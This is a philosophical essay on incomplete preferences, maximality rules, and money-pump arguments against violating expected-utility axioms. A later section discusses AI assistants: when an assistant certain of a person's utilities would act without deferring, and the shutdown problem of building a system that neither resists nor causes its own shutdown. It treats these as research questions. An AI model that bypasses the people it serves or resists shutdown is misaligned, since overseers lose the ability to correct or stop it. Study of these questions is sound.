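Suppose an agent values pay and interesting work, and prefers one job to another if and only if it is no worse on either value and better on at least one. She prefers job A to A−, which pays less for equally dull work. She doesn't rank A against job B, because A pays better and B is more interesting. For the same reason, she doesn't rank A− against B.

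None of the three jobs is optimal. An optimal job would have to be at least as good as both of the others, but neither A nor A− is at least as good as B, and B isn't at least as good as either of them. A and B are maximal because she doesn't prefer any other job to either of them, but A− isn't, because she prefers A to it.

Her preferences violate completeness, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't give her a utility function. If rationality requires completeness, she is irrational even before she chooses anything. Otherwise, a rational agent can face a few ordinary options and have no best one.

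Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*). He conceded that the other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard that people ought to meet.

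### Are unranked options just equally good?

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that the job hunter isn't indifferent between the dull jobs and the interesting one. If A− and B were equally good, anything better than A− would also be better than B. A is better than A−, so she would prefer A to B, but she doesn't. When two options really are tied, a small improvement breaks the tie. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes, for example, will take whichever one comes with an extra cent.

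The argument assumes that if A beats A−, and A− ties with B, then A must beat B. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires this when preferences are incomplete. He offers another test for whether two options are equally good, based only on what an agent could acceptably choose. Two options pass if, whenever both are available, either both are acceptable or neither is. When only A− and B are available, the job hunter could accept either. When A is available too, A− is no longer acceptable but B still is, so A− and B aren't equally good.

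The test can fail if there are too few options. With only these three jobs, it wrongly classifies A and B as equally good, because both are acceptable whenever both are available. A fourth job with scores of 10 and 2 would correct this by ruling out A but not B. Bradley acknowledges that the test needs a suitable third option for each pair.

### Does the agent have a ranking it can't see?

Defenders of completeness can point out that choice is unavoidable, since the job hunter will take A, take B, take A− or stay unemployed. But what she does doesn't necessarily reveal how she ranks these options. As Bradley says, someone who takes a banana when an apple is available shows only that her preferences allowed the banana, and they may have allowed the apple as well.

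A better defence is that she has a complete ranking but can't detect small differences in utility. Suppose the jobs' true utilities for her are 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for A−, and she notices only differences larger than 0.8. She can tell that A beats A−, but she can't tell B apart from either of them. Her reports then match the original example, even though A is the best job. The small-improvement argument shows that she doesn't regard A and B as equally good, but she could still have a hidden ranking.

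Larger improvements help distinguish the two explanations. If she has a hidden ranking, raising A's utility from 6 to 6.5 would make her notice that it beats B. Under her original rule, no pay rise would make her prefer A to B, because B would still be more interesting. That rule doesn't describe most people, who would take a dull job if it paid enough. A more realistic account would allow gaps in her ranking that a big enough improvement can close.

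### Several utility functions at once

We can get such gaps by giving the job hunter several utility functions instead of one. Let w be the weight she puts on pay, so a job is worth w × pay + (1 − w) × interest.

| Weight on pay | A | A− | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.80 | 4.40 | 6.00 | B, A, A− |
| 0.52 | 5.64 | 5.12 | 5.40 | A, B, A− |
| 0.7 | 6.90 | 6.20 | 4.50 | A, A−, B |

A scores higher than A− at every weight above 0, but higher than B only at weights above 0.5. Suppose she considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable and prefers one job to another only when it scores higher at all of those weights. She still can't rank A against B. But if a job scored 13 for pay and 2 for interest, she would prefer it to B, because it scores higher at every weight in her range.

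In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that this kind of representation works for lotteries in general. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them, even if they are incomplete. The agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough.

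The functions describe the agent only when taken together. Duarte proves a version of the result for choices with quantum-mechanical consequences, and warns that an agent's overall preferences can satisfy a condition that some of the functions violate.

"The best path for a utility function" is now ambiguous, because the agent has no single utility function. It could mean a path that is best according to every function in the set, in which case the job hunter has none, or a path that is best according to at least one of them, in which case both A and B qualify. Either way, she doesn't leave a best path for a worse one by choosing B over A. Taking A− when A is available is still a mistake, because A ranks higher under every weight in her range.

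The same set of functions can also represent ignorance about which function is correct. Suppose one weight correctly describes what she cares about, and she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.52 or 0.7. Averaging over the three weights gives 5.78 for A, 5.30 for B and 5.24 for A−, so A is her best choice. If no weight is correct, she has no probabilities to average with, and her ranking stays incomplete.

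The gap could also come from vagueness. "A better job overall" may have no sharp meaning, just as no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. Each weight is then one way to make the phrase precise, and each gives a complete ranking with a best job. This preserves completeness in a limited sense, but it doesn't help her choose, because the best job depends on which weight she uses.

### When maximal options exist

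Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, reports a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1997. Every finite set of options contains a maximal one, meaning one to which the agent prefers no other, if and only if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Without cycles, an agent that keeps switching to something it prefers never returns to an option it has left, so in a finite set it must stop at a maximal one. If there is a cycle, the options in it form a set with no maximal option, because for each of them the agent prefers another in the set.

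For every finite set to have an *optimal* option, the agent's preferences must also be complete. If the agent leaves two options unranked, the set containing just those two has no optimal option, because neither is at least as good as the other. Other sets may still have one. For example, if the job hunter has to choose between A and A−, A is optimal.

Sen also showed that we can describe choosing a maximal option as if it were optimising, by treating unranked maximal options as equally good. This doesn't give the agent an ordinary utility function. A and B count as equal when all three jobs are available, and A− and B count as equal when they are the only two available. A single utility function that made both pairs equal would have to give A and A− the same number, but the job hunter prefers A.

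### Is it enough that nothing is better?

Sen thought a rational agent needs only a maximal option, and defended this with a new reading of Buridan's ass. In his version, the ass is unable to rank the two haystacks, rather than indifferent between them, and it prefers either to starving. Both haystacks are maximal, though neither is optimal. Taking either would save the ass's life, so Sen thought it would be foolish to wait for an optimal option.

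The job hunter is in the same position if refusing every offer leaves her unemployed. Waiting until one job is best would then leave her worse off than taking either A or B. Sen's rule never allows her to pass up a job she prefers to the one she takes, so it differs from settling for what is good enough. But it applies to her choices one at a time, so it leaves open whether a series of acceptable swaps could make her worse off.

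Jitendranath accepts that an agent with gaps in its ranking can pick a maximal option, but denies that the choice is justified. He defines a hard choice as one in which an agent can't make a rationally justified choice, and argues that unranked options produce hard choices. His example is Sophie, who must decide which of her two children a Nazi guard will let live. She can't rank the two outcomes, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies that she can justifiably choose either. Jitendranath finds this so counterintuitive that he counts it against the rule.

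Sophie's situation is terrible, but that doesn't show that both choices are unjustified. In William Styron's novel, the source of the example, an SS doctor forces her to choose which child to save and threatens to take both if she refuses. Saving one child is plainly better than losing both, so it would be odd to say that she has no justification for saving one. Calling both choices unjustified doesn't help her choose, just as calling every move in the number game irrational doesn't help the player.

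Jitendranath also has a formal argument, based on a principle about adding options. If the choice from a set isn't hard, and neither is the choice between a new option and anything you might select from that set, then adding the new option doesn't make the choice hard. In his example, a doctor has concluded that a patient has tuberculosis when her nurse asks about COVID-19. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, she still has a justified treatment after considering the nurse's question.

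The principle and Sen's rule together imply that no choice from a finite set is hard. An agent can't strictly prefer each of two options to the other, so every pair has a maximal option, and by Sen's rule no pair is hard. We can build any finite set from a single option by adding the others one at a time, and by the principle no addition makes the choice hard. Jitendranath concludes that anyone who believes in hard choices must reject Sen's rule or the principle, and he rejects Sen's rule.

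The proof is valid, but it adds little to the disagreement over Sophie. If an agent's preferences contain no cycles, every finite set has a maximal option, so Sen's rule alone excludes hard choices. The new principle matters only when there are cycles. Someone who agrees with Sen can deny that there are hard choices in Jitendranath's sense and still accept that many choices are agonising.

### Starvation doesn't make the haystacks equal

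In reply to the story of the ass, Jitendranath argues that if delay means starvation, the ass has a reason to rank the haystacks as equally good. This fills the gap in its ranking, and eating from either haystack is then justified because both are optimal.

If the threat of unemployment makes A and B equally good, it should also make A− and B equally good, because A− is better than unemployment too. By transitivity, A and A− would then be equally good, which is false because A pays more for the same work. Jitendranath could avoid this result by letting the ranking change with the list of available jobs. But the threat gives the job hunter a reason to take one of the jobs, and she can do that without deciding that A and B are equally good.

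Jitendranath also argues that we often don't know what we would lose by waiting. He imagines a doctor during the COVID-19 pandemic who must decide whether to prescribe chloroquine, when the trials are inconclusive and some patients have had serious heart problems. The doctor can't rank prescribing it against not prescribing it. Jitendranath thinks the doctor should investigate further rather than treat the two options as equally good.

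That is good advice when an agent can investigate before deciding. But a doctor with a patient in front of her is already withholding the drug while she investigates. If she has to decide today, she can use Sen's rule to determine which choices are acceptable on today's evidence.

### Are cycles easier than gaps?

Jitendranath thinks cyclic preferences are less troublesome than incomplete ones. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No option is optimal or even maximal, but he says the agent may treat all three as equally good and pick any of them.

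A reasonable-looking procedure can produce such a cycle. For example, an agent might judge options on three criteria and prefer whichever wins on most of them.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Here x beats y on criteria 1 and 3, y beats z on 1 and 2, and z beats x on 2 and 3.

His argument for allowing any of the three relies on a principle he calls κ. If you could choose one option from a set, and could choose a new option over it, then you could choose the new option from the enlarged set. For example, someone who could study economics rather than any other social science, and could study philosophy rather than economics, could study philosophy when all of them are available. In the cycle, the agent could choose y from y and z, and could choose x over y, so by κ it could choose x from all three.

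But the agent prefers z to x, and z is available. The principle doesn't account for this because it compares the new option only with the option the agent might have chosen before.

The jobs provide a counterexample to κ for anyone who accepts Sen's rule. The job hunter may choose B from A and B, and may choose A− when only A− and B are available. κ then implies that she may choose A− from all three jobs, even though A is better. Jitendranath avoids this result by denying that either choice between unranked jobs is justified. But then κ can't be used to persuade someone who disagrees with him about gaps.

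The rule for cycles also has an awkward consequence. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of lives that begins with two years of excruciating torture. Each later life contains slightly milder pain for twice as long, and the last contains millions of years of pain no worse than a hangnail. Temkin thinks each life is better than the next, but the last is better than the first. If he is right, Jitendranath's rule lets someone choose the two years of torture even when they could choose the hangnail life, which is better.

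Jitendranath sets this case aside because philosophers dispute whether it is a real cycle. John Broome, for example, doubts our intuitions about such large numbers. Jitendranath treats the lack of clear counterexamples as support for his rule, but that support is weak if clear test cases are so hard to find. His argument for treating cycles more leniently than gaps is unconvincing, even leaving aside the objection that others can drain money from an agent with cycles.

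### Stricter rules than Sen's

The philosopher Isaac Levi had a different objection to Sen's rule. He thought it allows too much. Suppose the job hunter hears about a fourth job, C, which scores 5 on both values. None of the other jobs is at least as good on both values, so C is maximal. But no weight makes it the best job, because C is always worth 5, while A is worth more than 5 whenever the weight on pay is above 3/7, and B is worth more whenever it is below 0.6. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions.

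As Jitendranath explains, Levi held that an agent may choose only options that are best according to at least one permissible utility function. Any mixture of permissible functions is also permissible, so intermediate weights count too. Under Levi's rule, the agent may choose A or B but not C.

A coin toss shows why this is plausible. If she tosses a fair coin between A and B, her average score is 6 for pay and 5 for interest, which beats C. So if the scores measure utility and she can toss a coin, C isn't even maximal. If she can't toss a coin, she might reasonably want a compromise, and Levi's rule looks too strict.

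Bradley's complaint concerns options that are equally good. He imagines a teacher who has only a range of marks for each student.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats students as equal in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

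Under Sen's rule, the teacher could choose either Ann or Carol for a prize. Bradley objects that Bob is ruled out because Ann is better, so Carol should be ruled out too if she is exactly as good as Bob. He proposes a rule called strong maximality, under which the agent eliminates every option that is worse than another available one, then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats the second step until no more options can be eliminated. The teacher would eliminate Bob and then Carol, leaving only Ann.

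The example depends on how the teacher handles trade-offs. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, and the job hunter left A and B unranked because of the same kind of trade-off. If the teacher also left Bob and Carol unranked, they would not be equal, and Bradley's rule would not eliminate Carol. Bradley proves that his rule and Sen's always agree when preferences are transitive, so they agree about the jobs.

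| Rule | Acceptable jobs from A, A−, B and C | Condition for some acceptable option in every finite set |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | Complete preferences with no cycles of strict preference |
| Maximality (Sen) | A, B, C | No cycles of strict preference |
| Strong maximality (Bradley) | A, B, C | No cycles of "at least as good as" that include a strict preference |
| Best on some permissible function (Levi) | A, B | At least one permissible function |

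All three weaker rules forbid A− and allow both A and B. The job hunter can therefore choose rationally without deciding whether Sen's, Bradley's or Levi's rule is correct, unless she is tempted by C.

### Should AI systems have incomplete preferences?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an AI assistant needs to represent gaps in the preferences of the person it helps. The assistant's own preferences have the same gaps because its only objective is to satisfy hers.

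Their model builds on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The person tells the assistant some of her preferences, and the assistant proposes a change to the status quo. The assistant can make the change immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she can accept the change or switch the assistant off and keep the status quo.

Suppose first that she has a single utility function. The status quo is worth 6 to her and the change is worth 10, but she chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the assistant knows all this, deferring to her has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, which is less than the 10 from making the change, so it makes the change without asking. Now suppose the assistant thinks the change is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The expected utility is 5 for making the change, 6 for doing nothing and 7.5 for deferring, so it asks her. Benavoli and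 colleagues prove more generally that if the person makes mistakes, an assistant that is certain of her utilities never does best by deferring.

They then give the person two utility functions and force her to choose between options she can't rank. In their model, she combines the functions using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the job hunter's weight on pay averages 0.52, with a typical variation of 0.05, she picks A over B about 66% of the time and almost always picks A over A−. Her reversals come from real trade-offs, but they look like mistakes to an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete. If the assistant is also certain of her average weight, it will choose for her instead of asking.

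Developers often train language models on forced comparisons, in which people must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues want to let people say that they can't rank the answers. The assistant would then score each action separately under each of the person's utility functions, and count one action as better only if it dominates the other. The researchers prove that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring.

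This guarantee is limited because an action that nothing dominates is maximal but may not be optimal. Suppose the job hunter has job A, and the assistant knows her scores and could move her to job B. In the model, she keeps the status quo unless the alternative is better, so deferring to her leads to (9, 2), while moving her immediately leads to (3, 8). Neither result dominates the other, so under Sen's rule the assistant may move her without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that an assistant in this position stays undecided and takes no action. This extra rule, not Sen's, protects her from being moved without being asked.

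Their argument also doesn't show that a safe assistant must represent gaps in a person's preferences. The problem with forced comparisons arises when the assistant is certain about the person's utilities. An assistant that wrongly assumes complete preferences may still defer if it is uncertain enough. Their 1,000 simulations of deferral all used a person with a single utility function, so the simulations tested the value of uncertainty but not the value of allowing gaps. In a separate example, they recovered two utility functions from 100 simulated choices.

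The shutdown problem is how to build a useful AI system that neither resists nor causes its own shutdown. The paper's solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which obeying the shutdown instruction always comes first and success at the task only breaks ties. Such a ranking can be complete, so the solution doesn't depend on gaps in the ranking either. The ranking violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build this ranking into a real system to future work.

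## Does an agent that breaks the axioms lose by its own standards?

If the job hunter may take either of two jobs she can't rank, she may swap job A for job B and then B for A−. She ends up with the same work at lower pay, although she never took a job she liked less than the one she was leaving.

A sequence like this seems to show what is wrong with breaking the axioms of expected utility. The agent prefers A to A−, so she has done badly by her own standards, even if she doesn't find completeness plausible.

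### The coherence argument

Yudkowsky has long argued that departures from expected utility are self-defeating. In one of his examples, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, so she ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

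Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. She could have kept the mushroom slice and the penny. Yudkowsky claims that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. A capable agent would notice this and stop, so we should expect capable agents to behave like expected utility maximisers. If this is right, it provides a reason to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which the theorem itself does not.

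The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents that break the axioms always lose by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about trades or losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closer. It represents each policy as a list of its utilities in each possible state of the world. If no other policy dominates a given policy, that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. But an agent has such a list only if its preferences are already complete and transitive, so the theorem can't show that they should be.

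Defenders of the axioms therefore need money pumps, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson provides one for each axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so his case depends heavily on his pump for completeness.

### When looking ahead doesn't help

If the pizza eater knows that all three offers are coming, she can look ahead and save her penny by declining the first. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works even on an agent with perfect foresight, and Ahmed discusses a version of it in *Rational choice*.

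Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and losing a cent or two never changes these preferences. She starts with A. On each of three mornings, she can pay 1¢ to swap what she holds for the option she prefers to it: A for C, C for B, or B for A. She knows all this in advance and reasons backwards from the last morning, when she will accept the swap whatever she is holding.

| Swaps on the first two mornings | What she holds on the third | What she ends up with |
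|---|---|---|
| None | A | C, minus 1¢ |
| One | C, minus 1¢ | B, minus 2¢ |
| Two | B, minus 2¢ | A, minus 3¢ |

She prefers each result in the right-hand column to the one above it. On each of the first two mornings, an extra swap moves her down a row, so she accepts. She ends up back with A but 3¢ poorer, when she could have refused every offer and kept the 3¢.

An agent's preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B and another $1 to swap B for A, then accepts $1 to go back to C. It ends up with C again and $1 poorer. But if the agent has a gap between A and C, meaning that it leaves them unranked instead of being indifferent, an extra dollar may not be enough to make it prefer C, so it can keep A and the pump can fail.

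### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the pump from A to B to A− in 1997. It is weaker than the pump against Alice, whose preferences required her to accept every offer. The job hunter's preferences allow her to accept or refuse each swap, so the pump shows only that she might lose.

Thornley points out that an agent can remove even this risk by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the job hunter refuses A− because she likes it less than A. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A− to B.

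We can prove that the rule works if the agent knows which offers are coming, there are finitely many of them, nothing depends on chance, and its strict preferences are transitive. The agent lists every result it could end up with. Because the list is finite and its preferences contain no cycles, at least one result is maximal, meaning that the agent prefers nothing else on the list to it. The agent picks a maximal result and makes the choices that lead to it. Everything it turns down along the way was also on the list, so the rule never rules out those choices, and the agent never has to pass up anything it prefers to the result it gets.

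In 2023, Sami Petersen formally analyzed agents with incomplete preferences, using a version of Bradley's strong maximality for sequences of choices. He proved that an agent following his rule avoids dominated strategies. He also proved that if the agent knows the whole sequence and nothing depends on chance, the rule doesn't force it to act as if its preferences were complete.

The rule can fail when the job hunter doesn't foresee what her options will be. Suppose she gives up A for B, and then B's employer unexpectedly goes bankrupt. The only job left is A−. The rule forbids her to take it, because she turned down A, but it also forbids unemployment, which she likes even less. She should obviously take A−, so the rule needs an exception for cases where it would forbid every option. She still ends up with less than she could have had, but so could any agent that didn't foresee the bankruptcy,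 including one that maximises expected utility.

Gustafsson rejects a similar policy in his book. He defends decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose at some point depends only on what it can still reach from there. When the job hunter considers A−, job A is gone, so she has no reason to refuse A− just because she once had A. A− is no worse than anything still available. He adds that a wish to avoid pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences.

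Thornley replies that he is predicting how artificial agents will behave, not claiming what rationality requires. A capable agent might follow the rule whether or not it has a reason to, so the money pump doesn't show that capable agents will have complete preferences.

Neither that reply nor Gustafsson's objection settles whether the job hunter is irrational. If she has no reason to refuse A−, she also has no reason to accept it, because she ranks neither job above the other. Separability permits both choices, so she doesn't violate it by following the rule. The pump shows that a series of permitted choices can end badly, but that isn't enough to show that an agent that avoids the series is irrational.

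Yudkowsky objected that the defence proves too little, because even a rock avoids dominated strategies if it has no preferences. He wanted to see a powerful agent that broke the axioms without pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, in which case its preferences are complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences is different, because it has many strict preferences and acts on them.

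The rule does make such an agent look more like one with complete preferences over time. Once the job hunter has swapped A for B, she treats B as better than A−. Each rejection closes some gaps, and if she turned down a wide enough range of options, she might eventually act as if she had none. But an observer could detect a gap before then. Suppose she first chooses A over B, later swaps A for B, and then refuses to give up B for A+, which pays slightly more than A. The rule allows all three choices. The first two suggest that she prefers neither A nor B, and by the small-improvement argument, the third shows that she wasn't indifferent between them.

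### What a gap can cost

An agent with gaps in its ranking can also lose by missing out on gains that it would have made with a complete ranking. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude from this that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, although Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite.

Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. The pair's joint preferences have gaps wherever the friends disagree.

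| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

The vetoes can lower the expected utility of both John and David. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, and the expected utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni with equal chances, and their expected utilities rise to 2 and 2.5.

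If the pair starts with anchovy 75% of the time, giving up his veto completely would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. The solution is a random contract in which John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy is still 75%, but the other 25% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

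Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract exists whenever a system prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto makes anchovy more common, and raising the probability that David gives up his makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves its frequency unchanged. They also show that a utility function fits the system's preferences if its ranking has no gaps of this kind. They conclude that a system with gaps has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking until it is a utility maximiser.

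The argument succeeds against an agent that refuses every swap between unranked options. An agent that compares whole policies in advance, as the job hunter does when she heads for a maximal result, would already choose the contract's policy because it prefers the result. It may well look like a utility maximiser. If it can randomise among finitely many policies and has finitely many utility functions, any policy that it ranks below no other maximises the expected value of some weighted average of those functions. But the weights can differ from one problem to the next, so the agent acts as if its preferences were complete within each problem, while no single utility function need fit all of its behaviour.

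A gap in an agent's preferences also doesn't always hurt it. A job hunter who chooses only once between A and B gains nothing by ranking them beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell also list weaknesses of their model. The friends think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade, they have to agree about which offers are likely, and the value of holding a topping may change as time runs out.

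### The Allais choices

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and you choose between gambles P and Q, and separately between R and S.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
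| R | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| S | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose P over Q, because P is certain, and S over R, because 10% and 11% seem about the same. But tickets 12–100 pay the same whether one chooses P or Q, and the same whether one chooses R or S. On tickets 1–11, P pays the same as R, and Q pays the same as S. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers P to Q to prefer R to S.

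Arithmetic also shows the conflict. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. Preferring P to Q requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v must be below 1.1, but preferring S to R requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who choose P and S. She argues that a utility function doesn't determine how much an agent should care about a small chance of a very good result, and that rational agents can differ about this. Her rule starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that better outcome or one above it. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² is more cautious, because it gives less weight to improvements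 it may not get.

With r(p) = p² and v = 2, the gambles have these values:

- P: 1
- Q: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901
- R: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- S: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

This agent prefers P to Q and S to R. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and she never prefers a gamble that does worse on every ticket. But Q has an expected utility of 1.09 and P has only 1, so she knowingly takes the path with lower expected utility. If Buchak is right, she isn't making a mistake.

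### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

Buchak's agent can prefer one plan at the start and want to abandon it later if the draw happens in stages. Suppose she first learns whether her ticket is among 12–100. If it is, she wins $1 million. Otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing P, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing Q, so at the start she prefers the plan to take the million. But if she reaches the choice, she will want to gamble, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the certain million is worth 1.

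A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and treats it as fixed, so she treats entering the draw as getting Q. If someone offers her $999,000 to stay out, she accepts, because she values a sum that close to a million at more than 0.9901. She loses by her own standards, because she could have entered the draw, taken the certain million when the choice came up, and been $1,000 richer whatever her ticket.

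A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out. She enters the draw, and if she gets to choose, she takes the million, even though by then she would rather gamble. She turns down the $999,000, and no money pump of this kind can exploit her.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which requires the resolute gambler to choose something she likes less than an available alternative. The job hunter's rule is easier to defend because it never requires this. Gustafsson's separability principle directly rules out the gambler's choice, because tickets 12–100 no longer matter by the time she chooses. Her best reply is that she evaluates whole plans, and that abandoning this one halfway would bring back the loss.

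An agent that obeys independence never faces this conflict, because it still prefers its original plan when the time comes to act. This is an advantage, but whether an agent without it is irrational depends on whether rationality applies to single acts or to whole plans. Meacham disagreed with Arntzenius and colleagues about the same issue in the case of Satan's Apple.

### Judging preferences by where they lead

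Ahmed proposes a definition of rationality that keeps only what is persuasive about money pumps. Under this definition, an agent's choices are rational if and only if, in every sequence of decisions, they could lead only to results the agent would have accepted from the full list of possible results at the start. He wants the definition to give an irrational agent a reason to change that the agent itself can recognise.

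Suppose a drinker always takes more wine over less when choosing between two amounts, but would pick exactly one glass from all the possible amounts. At a party, the host offers a first glass and, if the drinker accepts, a second. The drinker ends up with either no glasses or two, and wanted neither. If the host offers beforehand to limit the drinker to one glass, a drinker who foresees this will accept. This pattern is irrational on Ahmed's definition.

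An agent with circular preferences can avoid being money-pumped. Suppose that from the full list of four results, Alice would accept anything except A minus 3¢. On the first morning, she sees that accepting the swap could lead to A minus 3¢ and refusing can't, so she refuses. Every result she can now reach is acceptable to her. She still has circular preferences between pairs, but she avoids the pump by considering which results are worth having given everything she could still get, rather than comparing only the two results that accepting and refusing would lead to.

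The job hunter's preferences also qualify. She would accept either A or B if offered A, A− and B. If she knows that swapping A for B will be followed by an offer of A−, and that she might accept it, she can keep A. Unlike Thornley's rule, which depends on her earlier choices, this protection depends on her foreseeing later offers.

The definition permits too much, though. If Alice would have accepted any of the four results from the full list, her choices are rational under this definition even if they leave her with A minus 3¢. Ahmed allows that a result can be worth choosing from a long list even if the agent prefers another item on it in a direct comparison. That may be true of some results, but it's hard to see how having B and C available could make it acceptable to lose 3¢ for nothing.

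Ahmed's appendix extends his definition to uncertainty, where it requires something close to independence. In the Allais case, the choice between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million can come up in two lotteries, one in which tickets 12–100 pay a million and one in which they pay nothing. An agent that chooses the same way in both ends up with P and R or with Q and S, so if it wanted P and S, it fails to get what it wanted from one of the lotteries. Ahmed finds it odd that his definition requires near-independence but not transitivity. But the argument assumes that the agent must treat the two choices alike, which a resolute chooser denies. She takes the million in one lottery and gambles in the other, because she had a different plan for each.

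### Any behaviour maximises something

All these arguments depend on how we describe the outcomes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and others have pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. As with policies, the function can assign 1 to every history that fits the agent's behaviour and 0 to every other. Even when chance affects the results, the agent guarantees itself a utility of 1 by acting as it does.

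The pizza eater then has no circular preferences. A mushroom slice after three swaps is a different outcome from a mushroom slice at the beginning, and she may value it a penny more. The Allais choices can also be made consistent with maximizing expected utility. Let $1 million be worth 1, $5 million be worth 1.2, ordinary nothing be worth 0, and "nothing, after giving up a certain million" be worth −2. The expected utility of Q is then 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 from a certain million, and S beats R by 0.12 to 0.11.

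If we allow every such description, the claim that leaving the best path is irrational rules out no behaviour. We can avoid this by limiting what the utility function may depend on. In Allais's case, if we count only the money the agent ends up with, P and S conflict with expected utility. We could also accept a utility function only if it is much simpler than a full record of the agent's behaviour.

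But someone has to justify the limit. If a person would suffer from knowing they gave up a guaranteed million, the description with −2 is accurate and their choices are consistent. If they wouldn't, the −2 only makes the calculation match their choices. We can't determine which is true from the choices alone, so we need to know what the agent cares about before the coherence argument can show that the agent has lost anything.

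### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

Suppose we settle the description and the pizza eater really has lost a penny for nothing. The loss seems like an obvious reason to change her preferences, but she can also conclude that the penny was well spent, because it bought the first swap and she considered each swap an improvement. Her preferences between pairs don't determine which conclusion is right. They also don't determine which of the three preferences she should drop, and dropping any of them means giving up something she currently prefers.

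Ahmed's definition gives a better answer. If she would never pick "mushroom, minus a penny" from a list that included "mushroom", then her choices lead to a result that she herself rejects, and she has a reason to change something. But she doesn't have to change her preferences. She could plan ahead, bind herself, or remember what she has already had.

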